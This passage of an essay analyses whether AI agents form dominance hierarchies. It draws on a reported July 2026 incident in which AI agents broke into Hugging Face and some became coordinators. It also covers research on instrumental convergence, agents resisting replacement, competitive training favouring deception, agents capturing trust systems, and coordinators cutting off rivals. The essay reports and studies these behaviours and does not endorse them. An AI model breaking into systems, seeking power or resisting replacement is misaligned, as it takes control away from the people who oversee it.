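Several things could explain why some agents became coordinators. PHASEONE arrived early, when a few dozen agents were on the board, and may have kept an advantage as others joined. Another agent became an important coordinator soon after a technical success of its own, so prestige seems a better explanation in its case. The agents had also learned words such as "veto" and "owner" from human writing, so they may have been imitating human organisations. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, so a habit that the model picked up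 in training would appear in every copy. The 1,200 copies are therefore much weaker evidence about other AI agents than 1,200 independent cases would be.

The incident also ended too soon to show whether any agent's rank would have lasted. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had stopped, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified in the break-in. PHASEONE's falling share suggests that its position was already weakening, but it is unknown whether the other agents would have kept following the newer coordinators, replaced them or managed without them.

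## Which arguments carry over to AI agents

Most arguments for hierarchy rest on a premise about the group's members, for example that they find it hard to keep in touch, that their past victories affect later contests, or that they have something worth fighting over. Many of these premises hold naturally for hens and people, but some hold for AI agents only if their builders design them that way.

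### The cost of keeping up

In the argument from counting links, a tree is efficient because people can keep up only a few contacts. An AI agent can post a message to 1,000 others as easily as to one, but the others still have to read it. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, its context window, is measured in tokens, which are fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word.

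Suppose 100 agents each post 500 tokens an hour. To follow all the others, each agent must read 99 × 500 = 49,500 tokens an hour. That reading would fill a million-token context window in about 20 hours, even if the agent did no work of its own.

In a tree with a span of ten, one agent directs ten others, who direct the remaining 89. The table compares the two arrangements, assuming that agents in the tree read only posts from their superior and direct subordinates.

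| Tokens read per hour | Everyone reads everyone | Tree with a span of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest agent | 49,500 | 5,000 |
| Agent at the bottom | 49,500 | 500 |
| Whole group | 4,950,000 | 99,000 |

The tree cuts the group's reading by a factor of 50. It also leaves the top agent with much less information, because each of its ten subordinates has to fit the news of nine or ten agents into 500 tokens.

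Whether the saving is worth this loss depends on the price of tokens. At $1 per million tokens, 100 agents could read everything for a total of about $5 an hour, which is negligible for most firms. For 1,000 agents, the total would be about $500 an hour, because ten times as many agents would each read ten times as much. The true cost would be higher because the program resends the whole record to the model at every step, though providers often charge less for text the model has just processed.

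A shared board with a search function is another way to reduce how much agents read. An agent that looks up the ten most relevant posts each hour reads 5,000 tokens, as much as the busiest agent in the tree, and no superior has chosen the posts. Whatever ranks the posts influences what everyone sees, but an ordinary search program can rank them without having any aims of its own. The need to limit reading is therefore a good reason to filter messages, but a much weaker reason to put one agent in charge of others.

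### Knowledge that copies share

Garicano's pyramid of experts depends on knowledge being expensive to acquire. Copies of one model all have the same trained knowledge, so a group gains nothing by making one of them the expert. The copies learn different things during their runs, but one can pass its record to another. The record then takes up part of the recipient's context window.

The argument works better for groups that mix cheap and expensive models. Suppose a cheap model costs one unit per problem and solves nine in ten, while an expensive one costs ten units and solves them all. If the cheap model tries first and passes on only its failures, the average cost is two units per problem (1 + 0.1 × 10), compared with ten for sending everything to the expensive model. The saving depends on the cheap model detecting its own failures. The expensive model answers questions, as Garicano's experts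 do, and doesn't need to direct the other models.

### Memory, names and scores

In the models where small advantages grow, equality survives if old advantages fade faster than new ones build up. Builders of AI agents can set how fast advantages fade. A win or loss usually doesn't change the underlying AI model, so it affects later meetings only if the program saves a record and the agents can recognise one another or see one another's results. A builder who clears the records and renames the agents every day, and hides all scores, should see very little lasting hierarchy unless some agents are more capable than others.

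Builders have good reasons not to do this. An agent with a new name every day can cheat a partner and return unrecognized. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026), an essay written with Harry Law, points out that norms, reputation and law give people reasons for restraint, and that AI agents have no such "social fabric" yet. The essay compares the agents to a fleet of 100 fishing boats whose captains hear a warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back, but ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer captains will heed the warning next time.

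The records that would keep agents honest could also help a few of them gain an advantage over the rest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes persistent agents as accumulating resources, reputation and information beyond any single decision to deploy them. It also warns that differences in information or capability can compound when the same agents deal with each other repeatedly.

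How customers use reputations matters as much as whether reputations exist. Suppose 100 agents have ratings between 90 and 99 out of 100. If every customer hires the agent with the highest rating, that agent gets all the work, even if it leads by only a tenth of a point. If customers instead choose at random among agents rated 90 or more, each agent gets about 1 per cent of the work. Both rules punish an agent whose rating falls to 50 for cheating, but only the first makes one agent dominant.

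### Something to fight over

Animals form clear rankings mostly where one of them can keep food, mates or some other resource from the rest. For AI agents, the nearest counterparts are computing power, permissions (such as access to a file or the right to spend money) and continued operation. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable agent would tend to seek such things whatever its goal. More resources make almost any goal easier to reach, and an agent usually can't reach its goal after it has been switched off. Bostrom later developed this argument under the name "instrumental convergence".

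Agents that seek resources will form a hierarchy only if several other conditions hold. They must want the same resources, and taking them from one another must be easier than sharing them or asking the operator for more. The same agents must also keep winning, so that the losers learn to yield. A builder can prevent much of this by giving every agent a fixed quota that the others can't touch. Computing power would then be hard to monopolize, like grass spread over a hillside and unlike a heap of grain.

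Seeking resources also takes time. Suppose an extra permission would shorten a job by 10 per cent but take two hours to obtain. On a ten-hour job it would save one hour, so the agent would finish an hour later than without it. On a 100-hour job it would save ten hours, so the agent would finish eight hours earlier. The permission is worth seeking only for jobs longer than 20 hours, so the instrumental argument gets stronger as people give agents longer jobs.

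Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, observe that no existing software agent sets its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. The instrumental argument still applies to these agents, because it covers goals from any source. But since developers supply the overall goal, they can weaken the motive, for instance by setting goals with a deadline and a fixed budget.

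Survival may also matter less to an AI agent than to an animal. If another copy can use the agent's record to finish the job, ending the first run does little to set back the agent's goal. An agent would have more reason to resist being replaced if its replacement were going to pursue a different goal.

Training could give AI agents a motive to compete even when their task doesn't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) suggests that competitive training could favour traits such as aggression, selfishness and deception. This might happen if developers select agents by how well they do relative to others, because an agent can then get ahead by making its rivals do worse. Developers therefore partly determine whether agents have a drive to compete.

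Even agents that compete for resources might not form a dominance hierarchy. In *Three Notions of Power*, John Wentworth calls dominance a simple trick that evolved to help animals of limited intelligence avoid harmful fights. He expects more capable agents, including future AI, to depend on it much less. He thinks their power would look more like bargaining power (the ability to get things in trade) or the know-how to get what they want directly.

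His examples show that someone can have a lot of one of these and very little of another. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to the Chinese emperor Zhu Di, but he often gave them gifts worth more than the ones they had brought. When Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, Instagram's founders gained great bargaining power but had only 13 employees to command. In 1774, the English farmer Benjamin Jesty protected his family from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, a milder disease. Louis XV of France, who had authority and wealth but not this knowledge, died of smallpox the same year.

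A reader objected that dominance underlies defence, law and taxes, so it will stay crucial no matter how intelligent agents become. Wentworth and the reader partly mean different things by dominance. Wentworth means an instinct to submit, which AI agents may not have. If dominance means a credible ability to make others worse off, an agent that can revoke another's permissions has it, and the other agent can't escape just by being clever. Wentworth's argument also allows power to become highly concentrated, because a few agents can end up with most of the bargaining power.

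### Copies of one model

Ten copies of one model can divide 1,000 numbered files among themselves without a manager or any messages. If each copy is assigned a different digit from 0 to 9 and takes the files whose numbers end in that digit, every file gets done once. The copies only have to think of the same rule, which they are more likely to do than ten unrelated agents.

If nothing distinguishes the copies, however, they may all start on the first file or all wait for another copy to begin. An easy solution is to follow whichever copy posts a plan first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents tend to treat delegated requests as authorized. Copies of a model with this tendency all share it, so any group of them might produce a leader within minutes.

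Following the first plan creates a lasting rank only if the same agent keeps going first. If ten copies are equally quick, the one that led the first job has a 1 in 10 chance of leading the second, and a 1 in 100 chance of leading both the second and the third. But if the agents remembered which agent led last time and waited for it to start, early luck would produce a winner effect, and the group might keep its first leader indefinitely.

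Copies may also be bad at noticing that a leader is wrong. If ten independent reviewers each miss a mistake 20 per cent of the time, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases, whereas ten copies with exactly the same blind spot will all miss it 20 per cent of the time. Boehm's foragers restrained would-be rulers, but a group of copies might fail to do so because none of them would see a problem.

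Copies of the same model can have different interests. A manufacturer and its supplier could negotiate through two copies of one model, with the manufacturer's copy told to get the lowest price and the supplier's the highest. The copies would have as much to bargain over as any two unrelated negotiators, though each might be unusually good at guessing the other's next offer.

### Hierarchy by design

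Developers often put one agent, called an orchestrator, in charge of the others. In the designs that IBM's *What are hierarchical AI agents?* describes, the top agent also interprets the user's request and forms the plan. The other agents may get tasks only from the top agent and have no way to contact one another, so its authority comes from the software and doesn't show what the agents would have done by themselves.

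People may choose an orchestrator for reasons that have little to do with how agents work best. A customer may want one agent to instruct and one log to read when something goes wrong. A company worried about liability may want a single point where a person can approve or stop the work. An orchestrator could be worth having for these reasons even if a flat team were slightly faster.

Hierarchy could still spread through the industry without anyone intending it to. Hammond and colleagues compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to natural selection, because these choices help determine which systems people copy and which they abandon. Suppose one system in ten has an orchestrator, and the number of such systems grows 10 per cent faster than the number of flat ones with each product generation. They would make up half of all systems after about 23 generations, or after six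 if they grew 50 per cent faster.

Market selection could just as easily favour flat systems if they sold better. It works on products, so it would explain why orchestrators are common but not why any particular agent is one. The builder can give the orchestrator's job to a different agent in the next version, and the old orchestrator cannot prevent this unless somebody has given it permissions that let it interfere.

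### Groups that act as agents

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan interviews an AI researcher who uses "hierarchical agency" to mean that agents make up a larger agent, which is quite different from command. Kulveit calls a system an agent if describing it by its aims is short and useful. For example, saying that a cat is chasing a mouse is much easier than describing every movement of the cat's muscles. By this test, a company is an agent, and so are the people who work for it.

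The larger agent is above its members only in that it contains them. A book club that chooses a novel every month can count as an agent, though it may have less power than any of its members. This kind of nested hierarchy, in which both the parts and the whole have aims, doesn't need a commander.

The two levels can strengthen or weaken each other. Kulveit gives a cult as an example of a harmful relationship, because its members lose some of their agency to the group. In a family that works well, the members can do more because they belong to it. He thinks existing mathematics describes such relationships badly. Game theory mostly deals with agents on the same level. Social choice theory covers how votes add up to a group decision, but not how a company might try to make its employees more loyal. Cults are especially hard to describe, because a member who has come to share the cult's aims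 will approve of what it does.

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Kulveit co-founded, wants to fill this gap with a "vertical game theory". He calls the project a moonshot and doesn't claim to have the mathematics yet. Hierarchical agency is therefore useful for describing groups, but it can't yet predict which collections of AI agents will start to act as one.

In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) distinguishes swarms from tribes. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, members respond to their neighbours. A tribe also has shared norms, institutions that outlast individual members, and people whom others imitate because of their prestige. Both can act together without a chain of command, but some members of a tribe have more influence than others. AI agents that learn from one another's successes could also acquire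 prestige, even if nobody gave orders.

Kulveit worries more about what happens to people than about which AI agent outranks another. Companies and states could gradually move their thinking from human brains to AI while remaining the same agents. He suspects that these organizations treat people well partly because they need them. He compares this to the situation in states that get their income from oil or diamonds, which he expects to be less democratic on average because they depend less on their citizens. Filan brought up Norway and Australia, and Kulveit replied that it may matter whether good institutions came before the resource wealth. The study of ancient states showed a similar pattern, which gives him some support.

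He doubts that the world is heading toward a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker at the highest level. His research group studies "ecosystems" of AI systems in which no single agent has enough power to take over. But the group assumes this balance of power when it defines the scenario, so the scenario isn't evidence that the balance would last.

### Where power could concentrate

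Hammond and colleagues describe how AI systems could gain a more central role in a network than anyone intended. Agents may choose to deal with other AI systems rather than with people because AI is faster, cheaper or more readily available, or because they are biased towards it. The resulting network could distribute resources or power unequally. Most research on the risks of multi-agent systems concerns other problems, such as agents that fail to coordinate or that collude when they should compete.

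Hammond and colleagues call this a kind of preferential attachment. But a general preference for AI partners would make AI agents more central as a group without making any one of them more central than the others. It could leave people at the edge of a network in which all the AI agents were equally central.

They also expect many agents to run on a small number of underlying models, because training the best ones costs so much, though they add that some newer developers had recently managed it more cheaply. If 10,000 agents ran on four models in equal numbers, one company's update could change the behaviour of 2,500 agents overnight. None of those agents would outrank the others, but the company would have power over them because it could alter or withdraw the model. It would have gained that power by being able to afford the training, not by winning contests between agents.

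Most speculatively, they suggest that a group of agents could seek power even if its members did not, because resources might be useful to the group as a whole. In early 2025 they knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed such a collective agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 may have formed one, though it is hard to tell from their messages whether the group had aims beyond those of its members.

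More recent work adds a danger from the safeguards themselves. If agents need lasting identities, some system has to vouch for them, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that the agents could attack or capture that system. An agent that controlled it could decide whom the others trusted, and so shut its rivals out of most dealings with them. That would be much closer to social power than having the most links or the highest rating.

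Much of this literature uses hypothetical scenarios. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, for example, uses scenarios about electricity grids and social welfare. Scenarios are a sensible way to find problems early, but they can't show how often power would concentrate if nobody intervened.

### The case for lasting ranks

One argument for expecting hierarchies among AI agents is that they can communicate easily. In a group of 100, an agent that can read 49,500 tokens an hour can follow the other 99 without managers in between. Easy communication may therefore remove the middle layers of a hierarchy and strengthen the top.

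Human rulers also depend on officials who have their own ambitions and may disobey, steal or stage a coup. An AI leader could put a copy of itself in every important post. If the copies kept the same aims, they would resist the leader far less than human officials resist a ruler. The copies might not stay loyal, since each would have its own task and record, but their aims would start out closer to the leader's than most officials' aims are to a president's.

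Customers may well ask for the remaining conditions. A business will often want agents that run for months, remember their partners and manage a budget. It will probably use models of different abilities, which their developers have trained to follow instructions. If it lets one agent allocate computing power to the others, that agent can reward obedience and punish refusal. Nobody would have to intend the result, because each feature is useful by itself.

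### The case for shifting or flat orders

However, an AI group could always have a leader without forming lasting ranks, because AI agents are easy to replace. Michels's officials stayed in office partly because nobody else had learned to do their jobs. Any copy of a model can take over a coordinator's record and continue the work, so leadership could pass to a different agent for each task with little loss. Unlike Michels's officials, a coordinator that steps down also loses no salary and doesn't have to go back to factory work.

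AI agents could also coordinate through prices. If a job can be split into pieces that buyers can check, each agent needs to know only what others charge and what its own work costs. Such a market can grow very large without anyone keeping track of all of it, whereas an orchestrator has more to read with each agent it directs. Markets work less well when the pieces keep changing or nobody can tell good work from bad. Even in a market, some agents could become much richer than others.

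A market needs somebody to enforce contracts. If one agent did this and otherwise left the rest alone, it would hold power over them, but there would be no further ranks among them. A sceptic can reply that an enforcer strong enough to stop every cheat is also strong enough to take what it likes. Wherever it left agents free to prey on one another, new ranks could form below it. The agents could instead enforce contracts together by refusing to deal with cheats, but this would require lasting identities and reputations, which also let small advantages grow.

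The two cases mostly describe different agents. Short-lived copies with fixed quotas have little to compete for and little time to build up a lead, while long-lived agents of unequal ability, with budgets and reputations, have more to compete for and more time to get ahead. Whether a coordinator keeps its position then depends heavily on who can change agents' permissions. If only people can, it stays for as long as its operators find it useful. If agents can change one another's permissions, a coordinator could cut off agents that refuse its instructions, including any that try to replace it.
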